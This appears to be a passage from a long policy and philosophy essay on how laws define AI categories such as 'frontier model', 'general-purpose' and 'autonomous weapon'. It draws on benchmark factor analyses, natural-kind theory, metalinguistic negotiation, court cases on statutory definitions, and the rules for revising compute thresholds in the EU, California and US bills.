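Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes many benchmarks in a similar way. It places models on one scale of general capability and fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark. A model's expected score may therefore rise steeply over a short stretch of the scale, and that stretch comes at different points for different benchmarks. If the curves are right, models pass many small thresholds one after another, with no single point at which everything changes. But the curves can't rule out a real break, because Epoch AI chose a smooth function.

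A different problem with later evidence is that researchers lack a good unit for measuring a jump. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay of August 2026, points out that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. Someone who gets six maths questions out of ten right is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. Epoch AI's index resembles IQ in this respect, since the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same size as the step from 115 to 130. Whether a new model was a leap can therefore depend on the measure. Critical mass doesn't have this difficulty, because a chain reaction either grows or dies out whatever scale is used.

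In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that progress sped up around the middle of 2024. A combined score for 19 models ran from 0 for the weakest, Llama 2 70B Chat, to 100 for o1-preview, with GPT-4 at 58 and GPT-4o at 86. But the change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models like o1. The smaller reasoning models probably fell below 10^26 operations, so a threshold at that level would not have marked the change.

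A fixed number of operations is a poor candidate for a natural boundary between AI categories. Even if capability jumps at some operation count, that count would fall, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance.

### One general capability or many

European law regulates "general-purpose" models, and there is a better case that this category has an underlying nature. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained this. The main component in human test results typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation. Language models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.68 even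 for benchmarks from different categories.

Several researchers have used principal component analysis, the method behind the Joint Research Centre's benchmark score, to see how much of the variation in models' benchmark scores one number can explain. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis of the data behind an index of 39 benchmarks, found that the main component captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. Models scored high on a smaller component if they were good at working as agents on a computer but bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Anthropic's Claude models, hence the title.

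Krakauer reported a larger share, 90%, for the 19 models with results on all five of a set of well-known benchmarks. Using four benchmarks and comparing only models from the same period, he found that the share rose and then fell:

| Period | Models | Share of variation in the main component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
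| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

He interprets the fall as specialisation, with the new reasoning models improving more on problems that need a long search than on tests of broad knowledge. He acknowledges that the samples are too small to establish this. With only four models, the main component would often account for half the variation or more even if the scores were random.

High correlations between benchmarks may also result from differences in release date. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

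None of these figures shows what causes the pattern. Psychologists separate the statistical regularity from the claim that one mental capacity produces it. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, held that each test draws on many small abilities and that scores correlate because these sets of abilities overlap. Epoch AI describes a similar choice for AI. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models have many of them because customers want them all and developers pay for each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's concentration on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be a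 benchmark for some unusual skill that developers had not trained for, but outsiders seldom know which skills those are.

A single scale of ability looks worse when people are compared alongside AI models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, notes that most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and score near chance on hard science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single ranking can produce both results. The researchers estimated four abilities for each person and model, roughly abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, work as an agent and older question-answering. Using all four predicted scores withheld from the analysis far better than using one. The best models ranked above every group of people on scientific knowledge. On abstract reasoning, they had probably passed the average person but remained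 below experts.

The evidence that a single scale fails is stronger than the evidence for these four abilities in particular. The average model or group of people had only about six scores, and the data filled 6% of the table. Repeated runs produced different sets of abilities without added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. The failure of the single scale doesn't depend on those assumptions. This failure matters to the American bills on superintelligence because people and models have such different strengths that a system that "exceeds" people in general has no fixed place on a scale.

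If the deep explanation is right, general capability is a real quantity and a regulator can learn something about untested dangers from ordinary tests. That still wouldn't show where "general-purpose" begins. Mass is a real quantity too, but things that weigh more than a kilogram do not form a natural kind.

### Whether autonomy is one property

Bix's discussion of "death" offers a way to test "autonomy". The criteria for life include a working body, lower and higher brain function, and the ability to feel pain. These used to be present or absent together, so nobody had to decide which one mattered. Medicine has since produced patients with almost every combination, and Bix doubts that there is a single event called death for scientists to discover.

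The features that people associate with autonomy also don't always occur together. They include acting without an operator, choosing among targets, adapting to surroundings, planning and being hard to stop. A sea mine acts for months without an operator but doesn't plan, while a language model might plan an attack well but wait for an officer to approve each step. Independence and planning are therefore different properties, and which machine is more autonomous depends on which property is meant.

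Boyd's theory allows for this, because a cluster can be real even if its members lack some of the properties, as long as some mechanism tends to bring those properties together. In war, radio jamming may push armies towards drones that can both fly and choose targets without a radio link. Users may also leave a system alone for longer if it plans better. But an engineer can take the next version of a system out of the cluster by adding an off switch or a requirement for approval, whereas animals can't choose to leave the cluster that makes up their species. Any cluster of this sort therefore depends on what armies order and companies build.

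### The argument from natures

Moore wrote about death and malice, not AI. Carried over to AI law, the argument would go like this:

1. A term such as "frontier model" names a kind that exists whatever a statute provides.
2. Legislators who use the term mean that kind, and their definition is their best description of it.
3. Evidence can show that the description is wrong.
4. When it does, judges should follow the kind and set the description aside.
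5. So a court could find that a model is a frontier model even though its developer used fewer than 10^26 operations.

The evidence on thresholds counts against premise 1, at least for "frontier model". Training compute and capability both seem to vary smoothly, and one strict account of natural kinds rules out smooth transitions between kinds. No atom lies between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18, but a developer can train a model with any number of operations between 10^25 and 10^26. A defender of the premise could reply, following Boyd, that species also have blurred edges. A species, however, is a cluster of properties that something holds together. High compute, high cost and high ability went together for a time, but DeepSeek-V3 showed that they can separate.

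Whether a model is "frontier" also depends on the date. Llama 3.1 405B fell behind the frontier, in the ordinary sense of the word, though its parameters did not change. A neptunium nucleus, by contrast, becomes plutonium when one of its neutrons turns into a proton, which is a change in the nucleus itself.

Premise 2 is more plausible than it looks. California's yearly review of its definition suggests that the legislators treated 10^26 as an estimate of something. But they assigned corrections to the Department of Technology and themselves, so a judge who corrected the number would be ignoring part of the statute.

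The weakest step is premise 4, because a law's purpose may not follow nature's groupings. The whale-oil jury reached a sensible result by classing together animals that zoologists separate. The philosopher John Dupré argues that there are countless real ways to sort the same things, depending on what one wants to know. If so, even with a perfect science of AI systems, legislators would still have to choose among several true groupings to suit their purpose. Flanagan (2013) objects more generally that theories of reference like Moore's can't account for common intuitions about legal meaning.

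Moore's transplant case remains powerful, since nobody wants surgeons to cut open a patient they could revive. But a judge can reach that result without appealing to the nature of death, by asking what the statute was for, which was to permit operations on people who were beyond saving. A developer also needs to know its duties before it starts training. A company that relied on the statute and stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations would have a fair complaint if a court then ruled that its model was a frontier model by nature.

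### Kinds that people make

Some kinds depend on people and can still support predictions. Moore thinks that words like "knife", "vehicle" and "malice" name *functional kinds*, whose nature is what they do within a larger system, not what they are made of. Boyd thinks definitions can depend on both the world and convention, to different degrees. He expects the definition of "gene" to depend almost entirely on the world and that of "fish fork" almost entirely on convention. Being legally married in New York depends on both, since it involves consent, which psychologists can study, and a member of the clergy, whose ordination is largely a matter of rules.

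Ian Hacking objected that social kinds differ from natural ones because classifying people changes how they behave. Boyd replied that this influence is an ordinary cause, and that the kinds it produces still exist and can be studied. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a real run on it. A legal threshold for AI could likewise create a real boundary between models. If many companies limited training to just under 10^26 operations to avoid the legal duties, there would eventually be a cluster of models below the threshold and a gap above it.

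Spaak doubts that functional kinds are of much use in law. Moore identifies a thing's function as the effect that contributes most to the goal of the larger system, and Spaak thinks this test is too indeterminate to settle what the function is. Things that share a function can also be made in many different ways and have little else in common, which leaves few general laws about them. Some apparent predictions are also empty, such as the prediction that a knife will cut, because we wouldn't call it a knife otherwise.

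For "frontier model", the middle position suggests looking at the company that develops the model. The developers of the largest models have similar budgets and hire from the same pool of researchers, and competition keeps them alike. Knowing that a company belongs to this group therefore helps predict what it will train next, whereas knowing that a model passed 10^26 operations is becoming less useful for this. This is a reason to favour the company-based rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, but it can't show that the compute threshold is false, only that it is badly chosen for its purpose.

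General capability could be a real cluster even in Epoch AI's contingent world, because customer demand would hold the abilities together. A regulator could reasonably infer from a commercial model's skill at chemistry and coding that it can do much else. But Epoch AI expects such broad progress to last only while developers can afford it. The inference would also be weak for a model that no general market had shaped, such as one that a government trained for a single task. Legislators can therefore be mistaken about generality, since a test for it may fail to predict what models can do, but they can't determine from evidence how general a model must be to qualify.

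"Autonomous weapon" fits Moore's account of functional kinds best, and Spaak's objections apply to it directly. Such a weapon strikes without a person choosing the particular target, but this is true by the usual definition and so predicts nothing. How often the weapon mistakes an ambulance for a tank depends on its sensors, its software and where its crew sends it, and a trial of a ship's gun is little guide to a drone. Drafters who worry about such mistakes would do better to regulate those features one by one, as the Geneva text does when it limits the area and duration of an attack, than to wait for someone to discover what autonomy really is.

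## Arguing over what a legal term should cover

If the nature of AI systems doesn't settle what "frontier model" covers, people have to decide, and they often argue about it by making plain statements about particular systems. For example, a campaigner at a hearing on a draft bill might say that Llama 3.1 405B is a frontier model, and a company's lobbyist might answer that it isn't. Like the engineer and the lawyer who argued over the same model, they agree about the model but mean different things by the term. Each has therefore said something true, but nobody at the hearing would conclude that the two agree.

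Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* that two people can mean different things by a word and still disagree, because each is pressing for a way of using it. Many philosophers have assumed instead that such people only seem to disagree, like an American and a German who use "billion" for different numbers. When people press for a usage by using the word, without openly discussing it, Plunkett and Sundell call the exchange a *metalinguistic negotiation*.

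### Disagreeing while both speak truly

On their account, two people disagree when one accepts something, such as a belief or a plan, that conflicts with what the other accepts, even if the sentences they say don't conflict. Suppose one student says that there is one proton in a helium nucleus, and another says no, there are two. On a common theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true. But the first student also conveyed that there is only one, which is wrong, so the second was right to object.

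People can also convey something about a word by using it. In an example from the linguist Chris Barker, a visitor at a party asks what counts as tall around here, and the host answers, "Feynman is tall". The visitor can already see Feynman, so she learns only about the local standard. If another guest objects, he and the host disagree about that standard, and they could find out what it is by asking around.

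Sometimes people argue over a word when there is no existing standard to find. Two cooks may agree about how a chili tastes but disagree about whether to call it spicy. Each is arguing for a threshold, because people stop adding spice once everyone in the kitchen accepts that a dish is spicy. Plunkett and Sundell (2023), in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, call the argument about Feynman a *descriptive* dispute about a word and the argument about the chili a *normative* one, and reserve "metalinguistic negotiation" for normative disputes.

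The same can happen with words that don't describe a matter of degree. The philosopher Peter Ludlow heard callers on sports radio argue over whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Both sides knew his races and his speed, but only one applied "athlete" to animals. On this analysis, they were arguing about which use of the word suited such a list, probably because they disagreed about whether a horse deserves that kind of praise.

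Plunkett and Sundell's legal example is "torture". The United Nations defines it as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. The US Justice Department at one time required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or the permanent loss of a significant body function. Two officials who agree about everything waterboarding does to a prisoner can therefore disagree about whether it is torture, and each is right under a different definition. They have good reason to keep arguing after they notice this, since American law punishes torture committed abroad with up to twenty years in prison.

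Chalmers would class the officials' dispute as verbal in his broad sense but not merely verbal. His view differs little here from that of Plunkett and Sundell, who ask whether the parties are in conflict rather than where the dispute comes from. The parties can be in conflict even if their dispute comes wholly from a disagreement about a word.

They also explain why people resist Chalmers's advice to drop the word. The radio callers were speaking to an audience that already admired "athletes", and restating the point in neutral terms would not have drawn on that admiration. Similarly, a senator could propose safety reports for "models above 10^25 operations", but listeners who hear "frontier" or "systemic risk" already have some idea why they should worry.

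### Whether people know they are arguing about a word

People in these arguments don't usually think they are discussing language. The two officials would say they were talking about torture, not about the word "torture". The philosopher Herman Cappelen has pressed this objection. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language*, Plunkett and Sundell reply that people can disagree about several things at once and often care less about the word than about the other things. Both officials care most about whether to waterboard prisoners. Plunkett and Sundell compare them to a couple who argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. The couple's argument is about Subarus, even though they are having it because they need to choose a car.

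This answers only part of the objection. If the analysis is right, each official misunderstands the other, since each thinks the other has contradicted him. The fact that they apply a word differently is not enough evidence for this, because people who share a meaning also apply a word differently when one of them makes a mistake, like the man who carelessly called every false statement a lie.

Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh (2022) argue in *The Limits of Metalinguistic Negotiation* that shared meaning is the better default explanation of serious moral and legal argument. Plunkett and Sundell infer from the officials' different habits in using "torture" that they mean different things by it, and hold that what unites the officials is a shared idea of the word's role in deciding how to treat prisoners. But people also differ over which moral and legal questions the word bears on, so by the same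 reasoning they would have different roles in mind and would be talking past each other.

Both objections are weaker against an argument in a legislature. Members of a drafting committee know that they are discussing a definition, because they have it in front of them and will vote on it. Plunkett and Sundell accept that people can argue openly about how to use a word, and the campaigner and the lobbyist at the hearing are continuing the committee's argument less openly. The members also don't have to guess the word's role, because the bill states which duties or penalties follow from it. Odrowąż-Sypniewska, in *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations*, thinks that such negotiations are less common than Plunkett and Sundell claim. Even if that is true of arguments about whether a dish is spicy, it may not be true of arguments in a legislature.

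A legislature can also end the argument by choosing what a term will mean. A judge has to apply a meaning that others chose, so in Plunkett and Sundell's terms the judge's question is mostly descriptive, while the legislature's is normative. Sometimes, though, judges can't find an answer because the legislators never settled the meaning.

### Judges and the words they are given

In a 1958 article in the Harvard Law Review, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the *core* of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its *penumbra*. He argued that logic alone cannot settle cases in the penumbra, so the judge has to consider what the rule ought to cover. He thought judges could apply most rules to most cases without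 doing this.

Lon Fuller replied in the same volume with the example of local patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a core case of a vehicle if anything is, yet it is hard to believe that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller concluded that judges always read a word in light of the rule's purpose, even when the case looks easy and they don't notice they are doing it. Hart conceded in the 1980s that a rule's obvious purpose can settle cases that ordinary usage leaves open.

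California's definition of "frontier model" has a penumbra because the word "broad" is vague, and its compute threshold can produce a case like Fuller's truck. A weak model just above the threshold clearly meets the definition, though it is hardly the kind of model legislators were worried about.

In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a tomato was a fruit or a vegetable. Under the Tariff Act of 1883, importers paid a 10% duty on vegetables but none on fruit. John Nix's firm brought tomatoes to New York from the West Indies in 1886, paid the duty under protest and sued the port's customs collector, Edward Hedden, to get it back. The lawyers read dictionary entries at the trial, and two dealers testified that "fruit" and "vegetables" had no special meaning in their trade. The Court accepted that botanists call a tomato a fruit, but it ruled unanimously for Hedden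 because people commonly call it a vegetable and eat it with the main course, not as dessert.

Plunkett and Sundell also use tomatoes. They argue that although a chef and a biologist define "fruit" differently, the biologist's definition is better in a biology class because it groups things that belong together in nature. The Court asked only which definition Congress had used, and evidence about ordinary speech could answer that question. Nobody disagreed about the goods themselves, as with the barrels of whale oil in New York.

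In *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022), a California appeals court ruled that the legal definition of "fish" could cover bumblebees, even though the ordinary meaning does not. California's endangered species law protects native birds, mammals, fish, amphibians, reptiles and plants, and its list does not mention insects. But the state's Fish and Game Code defines "fish" to include any "invertebrate". In 2019 the commission made four bumblebee species candidates for protection, which restricts killing them, and farm groups sued. They argued that the definition covers only invertebrates that live in water, and the trial court agreed.

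The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. It reasoned that the commission had protected a land snail in 1980 and the legislature had kept that protection when it rewrote the law four years later, so the legislators could hardly have meant "fish" to cover only aquatic animals. Bumblebees therefore count as fish under that law. When California's supreme court declined to hear the case, its chief justice warned that some people would misread the refusal as a ruling that bumblebees are fish, and pointed out that the legislature could amend the text.

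*Bond v. United States* (2014) also depended on a statutory definition, but had the opposite outcome. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her close friend was pregnant by her husband. Over several months she spread two toxic chemicals on the friend's car, mailbox and doorknob, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a judge sentenced her to six years. That law defines a chemical weapon as a toxic chemical, with exceptions for peaceful and some other purposes, and a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Read literally, the definition covers the chemicals Bond used.

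All nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand, but for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, pointed out that nobody would ordinarily call Bond's chemicals a chemical weapon. He used that ordinary meaning to narrow the definition, reasoning that Congress would have spoken more clearly if it had wanted to turn local assaults into federal weapons crimes. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the definition was clear and the term's ordinary meaning therefore irrelevant. He would have held that Congress had no power to punish what Bond did.

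Roberts presented his reading as what the law meant, and Scalia accused him of rewriting it. *Contested metalinguistic negotiation* (2023) examines cases like this, in which the parties dispute whether they are disagreeing about facts or about how to use a word. The justices seemed to apply the word "ambiguous" by different standards. Roberts thought a definition could be ambiguous because its literal reach was so improbable, while Scalia thought it was clear if its words were clear. If they were negotiating over how to use a word, it was more likely "ambiguous" than "chemical weapon".

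Plunkett and Sundell have extended their theory to disputes among judges about what makes something law. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin had argued that judges in such disputes must share one concept of law. Plunkett and Sundell answer that the judges may be negotiating over how to use the phrase "the law". A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, was not persuaded, because the judges' conflicting opinions don't always make explicit claims about "the law". The reviewer's example is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which New York's highest court refused to let a young man inherit under the will of the grandfather he had murdered.

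A developer might one day use *Bond* to argue that the ordinary meaning of "frontier" should narrow California's definition to exclude a model that newer ones have long since surpassed. The argument would probably fail, because Roberts relied heavily on the division of power between Congress and the states, which isn't at issue when a state court applies its own state's law. California also reviews its definition every year, which gives a judge less reason to narrow it.

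### How wet a wetland has to be

In *Defining Reality* (2003), the rhetoric scholar Edward Schiappa describes a dispute among American officials over how to define "wetland." George H.W. Bush had promised "no net loss" of wetlands during his 1988 presidential campaign. Landowners generally need a federal permit to fill a wetland, so whoever defines the word also decides who needs one.

In January 1989 four federal agencies agreed on a manual that identified wetlands by their water, soil and plants. About a week of saturated ground in the growing season could be enough. Farmers and builders complained that this covered land that looked dry for most of the year. In August 1991 the administration proposed a stricter test, strongly supported by a competitiveness council chaired by Vice President Dan Quayle. Under the proposal, land would have to be under water for 15 days in a row, or saturated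 to the surface for 21. Estimates of the land that would lose protection ranged from about a third to a half of the roughly 100 million acres of wetland outside Alaska and Hawaii.

Adopting the new test would not in itself have drained any land. But suppose it had taken 30 million acres out of the wetland category and developers had then filled 5 million of them. The country would have lost 5 million acres of wetland under the 1989 manual but none under the new test, so Bush could have said that he had kept his promise.

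Schiappa thinks people should ask how they ought to use the word "wetland", for what purposes, and who should decide, instead of what a wetland really is. Scientific evidence still matters under this approach. Once legislators say they want to protect flood storage or breeding birds, ecologists can show whether ground that is wet for ten days a year serves either purpose. If it does, a 15-day test is too strict for that purpose.

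Even without the word "wetland", the farmers and conservationists would still disagree about whether owners of such land should need a permit. They would disagree partly about how much good the land does and partly about whether its owner should bear the cost of preserving it.

The administration eventually abandoned its proposal after heavy criticism, and the argument moved to other words. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court did not change the definition of a wetland, but held that the Clean Water Act covers only wetlands with a continuous surface connection to a larger body of water.

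### Europe's new "safety component"

The EU made a smaller change of this sort to its AI Act in 2026. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a *safety component* of certain regulated products, such as a lift or a medical device, and the product must pass an outside assessment. The system's maker must then manage its risks, document it, keep logs and provide for human oversight. The original text defined a safety component as one that "fulfils a safety function" or whose failure endangers people or property, but didn't define "safety function".

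*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, keeps both tests and adds that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the preamble, this excludes systems meant solely to assist users, improve performance, automate a task or add convenience, and a system doesn't fulfil a safety function merely by being inside a regulated product.

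The first two rows of the table follow examples from the law firm DLA Piper, and the other two are hypothetical.

| AI feature | Meant to prevent harm? | Could its failure hurt someone? | Safety component now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts equipment down when it detects dangerous overheating | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cuts a plant's energy use, and wastes power if it fails | No | No | Probably not |
| Adjusts a boiler to save fuel, and could burst it if it fails | No | Yes | Yes |
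| Sets the pace of a packing line, and strains workers' wrists when it runs as designed | No | Not by failing | Probably not |

Manufacturers of features like the energy optimiser benefit from the change. Before July, they couldn't rule out a regulator finding some safety function in the feature and applying the full set of duties. Euronews (2026) reported that manufacturers welcomed the narrower scope. On almost any reading, the change adds no duties for any manufacturer, because the new clause restricts one of the two tests and leaves the other unchanged.

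The reduction may be small. The amendment excludes only systems that fulfil a safety function in some looser sense, that their makers don't intend for safety, and whose failure would endanger nobody. A legal summary on Mondaq describes it as a clarification. Whether it narrowed the term depends on how broadly regulators would have read "safety function", which they never had the chance to show because the duties for AI in products don't begin until 2 August 2028.

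*AI Omnibus deal*, from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, warns that AI in machinery can affect workers' safety, their pace of work and how closely employers watch them. EDRi argues that if makers describe such systems as optimisation or quality control, the effect on workers' rights may become harder to capture. The packing line shows how this could happen, since the harm comes from a system that works as its maker intended. Neither test covers that kind of harm, but the old tests didn't either. The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes many systems that allocate work or monitor employees.

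EDRi's complaint is stronger against another part of the regulation, which removed machinery from the products directly subject to the Act's high-risk duties. The emergency stop on a factory robot is still a safety component, but its maker will mostly follow the machinery rules instead. The European Commission must add matching requirements to those rules by August 2028. EDRi doubts that machinery law, which deals with physical safety, can also protect workers' other rights.

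### Whether anything is at stake in a label

Differences over a legal label can have practical consequences, so the sceptic's assumption that nothing is at stake in them is false as a general claim about law. Nix had a tenth of the value of his tomatoes at stake, Bond had six years in prison, and American landowners had tens of millions of acres that they might need a permit to fill. The consequences could change with the word even when the facts about the tomatoes, the chemicals or the ground stayed the same.

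The sceptic can defend the narrower claim that a legislature could attach the same duties to another word. If the EU had written "type B component" throughout, manufacturers would have lobbied just as hard over what it covered. The claim is weaker for words like "torture" and "chemical weapon", because they carry a stigma that drafters cannot give to "type B".

The stakes also depend on the law in which a word appears, as the two bills on superintelligence show, but a dispute with large stakes can still be only about a word. Nix and Hedden had money at stake, but they didn't disagree about what tomatoes are like. The lobbyist and the campaigner at the hearing probably do disagree about more than a word, such as how dangerous a model like Llama 3.1 405B is, and settling the definition wouldn't resolve that.

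A definition can also come to matter less without changing. Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which high-risk duties it will relax for products already covered by safety laws that protect people equally well. Each duty it relaxes will give the makers of those products one less reason to care whether a feature is a "safety component".

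## How the definitions are revised

In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended dozens of provisions of the AI Act and narrowed the definition of "safety component", but it did not change the threshold of 10^25 operations. The European Commission can change that number without a new law, whereas in California only the legislature can change the definition of "frontier model". These powers matter a great deal for compute thresholds because they go out of date quickly.

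### Who can change the number

Article 51(3) of the Act obliges the European Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art, given developments such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. More efficient hardware makes computing cheaper, so more companies can train models above 10^25 operations, which is a reason to raise the number. Better algorithms let a developer build a strong model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the clause as a statutory duty, but the Commission is the first to judge when a change is necessary. The Commission has said that it could adjust the number, add thresholds, or both.

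The Commission makes a change by adopting a delegated act and notifying the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The act takes effect only if neither body objects within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. They can block the new number but not replace it with another. Either can also revoke the Commission's power, although earlier delegated acts would stay in force. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either body opposes renewal.

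California's SB 53 gives the Department of Technology a much weaker role. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the department must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider how early a developer could tell that a definition covers it, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders could verify the result. Training compute does well on all three, so the department may find it hard to recommend a capability test even if it concludes that compute has become a poor proxy. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that suits the purposes of the state law. The legislature would then have to pass a bill to change the definitions, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold.

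Under the House text of the FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the 10^26 compute threshold and the revenue and spending tests by regulation, but could not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or leaving them unchanged. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations.

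The bill's criteria for setting the thresholds don't match the official's power, which is only to raise them. The official must choose the levels that best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. If by 2029 a developer could build a dangerous model with 2 × 10^25 operations, the criteria would favour a lower threshold, but the official could only publish a finding that no increase was warranted, and Congress would have to lower the threshold.

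There is a reasonable case for limiting the official in this way, because an official could otherwise extend federal duties to small companies without a vote in Congress. But the limit might also make an increase hard to undo. Agencies can normally repeal their own rules, but repealing a rule that had raised the threshold to 10^27 would lower it again, and a company could argue that the bill gives nobody the power to do that.

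The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is the most cautious about revision. It also defines an "advanced" system by a threshold of 10^26 operations, but a new definition would need Congress's approval before it took effect.

| Text | Who can change the definition | Direction | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up or down | Parliament or the Council can block the change |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | Up or down | It must pass a bill |
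| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A new under secretary of commerce | Up only | Public comment, then a 180-day wait |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (bill) | The Department of Energy, if Congress approves | Up or down | A vote in Congress |

Reviews every year or two may be too infrequent. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow 25-fold in the two years between the FRONTIER Act's reviews. At the rates in the *International AI Safety Report*, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 4 to 36 over the same period.

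### Why American agencies find updates hard

The United States used a similar threshold in the 1990s, when its export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, ordinary commercial computers soon exceeded the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

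A federal agency that wants to amend a regulation usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and wait another 30 to 60 days. This can take from several months to several years. For economically significant rules, a White House office also reviews the costs and benefits, which typically adds several months. An agency can skip some of these steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China.

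Updates are slow, and the courts have made them riskier too. Since *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference in 2024, a judge no longer has to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, warned that courts would now decide "what rules are going to constrain the development of A.I." The Institute for Law & AI's paper describes this as somewhat exaggerated, because an agency keeps its power to define a term if Congress explicitly granted that power, and only implied powers are at risk.

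The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models as good as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If a federal statute used the same wording but did not say who should work out the equivalent compute each year, an agency that published a figure of, say, 3 × 10^25 operations for 2027 would have to persuade a court that Congress had meant it to do so.

An explicit grant of power can still be too narrow. If Congress authorised an agency to update a compute threshold and a new kind of system then reached dangerous capabilities with very little training compute, the agency might have no power to add a capability test. Congress could write a broader authorisation, but that would expose the agency to the *major questions doctrine*, under which an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first relied on this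 doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), when it struck down a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants.

The Institute for Law & AI's paper describes a hypothetical law that licenses frontier models and lets the Commerce Department set the technical conditions. For ten years the department regulates by compute. It then adds a capability threshold to cover an economically important new kind of AI. Although the statute directs the department to update its conditions, a court that disliked regulation might find that instruction too vague to support such a large extension.

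The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this because it explicitly authorises the official to raise the numbers, but it doesn't let the official replace compute as the measure. The question would hardly arise under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because Congress itself would have approved the new definition. The European Commission has a similar limit, since delegated acts can change only the non-essential elements of a law, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The AI Act settles this for the threshold by expressly delegating the power to amend it, along with the power to supplement benchmarks and indicators.

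### How many models a fixed threshold will cover

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated how fast the number of covered models will grow in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They used a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI and worked in four steps:

1. They projected the world's total AI compute. It had grown 6.3-fold a year in the database, while another forecast gave 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which comes to about 4.1-fold.
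2. They assigned 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, research and other uses.
3. They assumed that the largest training run of a year takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute, and that each tenfold band of model sizes gets about ten times as much compute as the band below it. In 2023 the top band took 90%.
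4. They filled each band with randomly chosen model sizes until the compute ran out, and repeated the whole simulation 1,000 times.

The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the range that contains 90% of the simulations.

| Threshold | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
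| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

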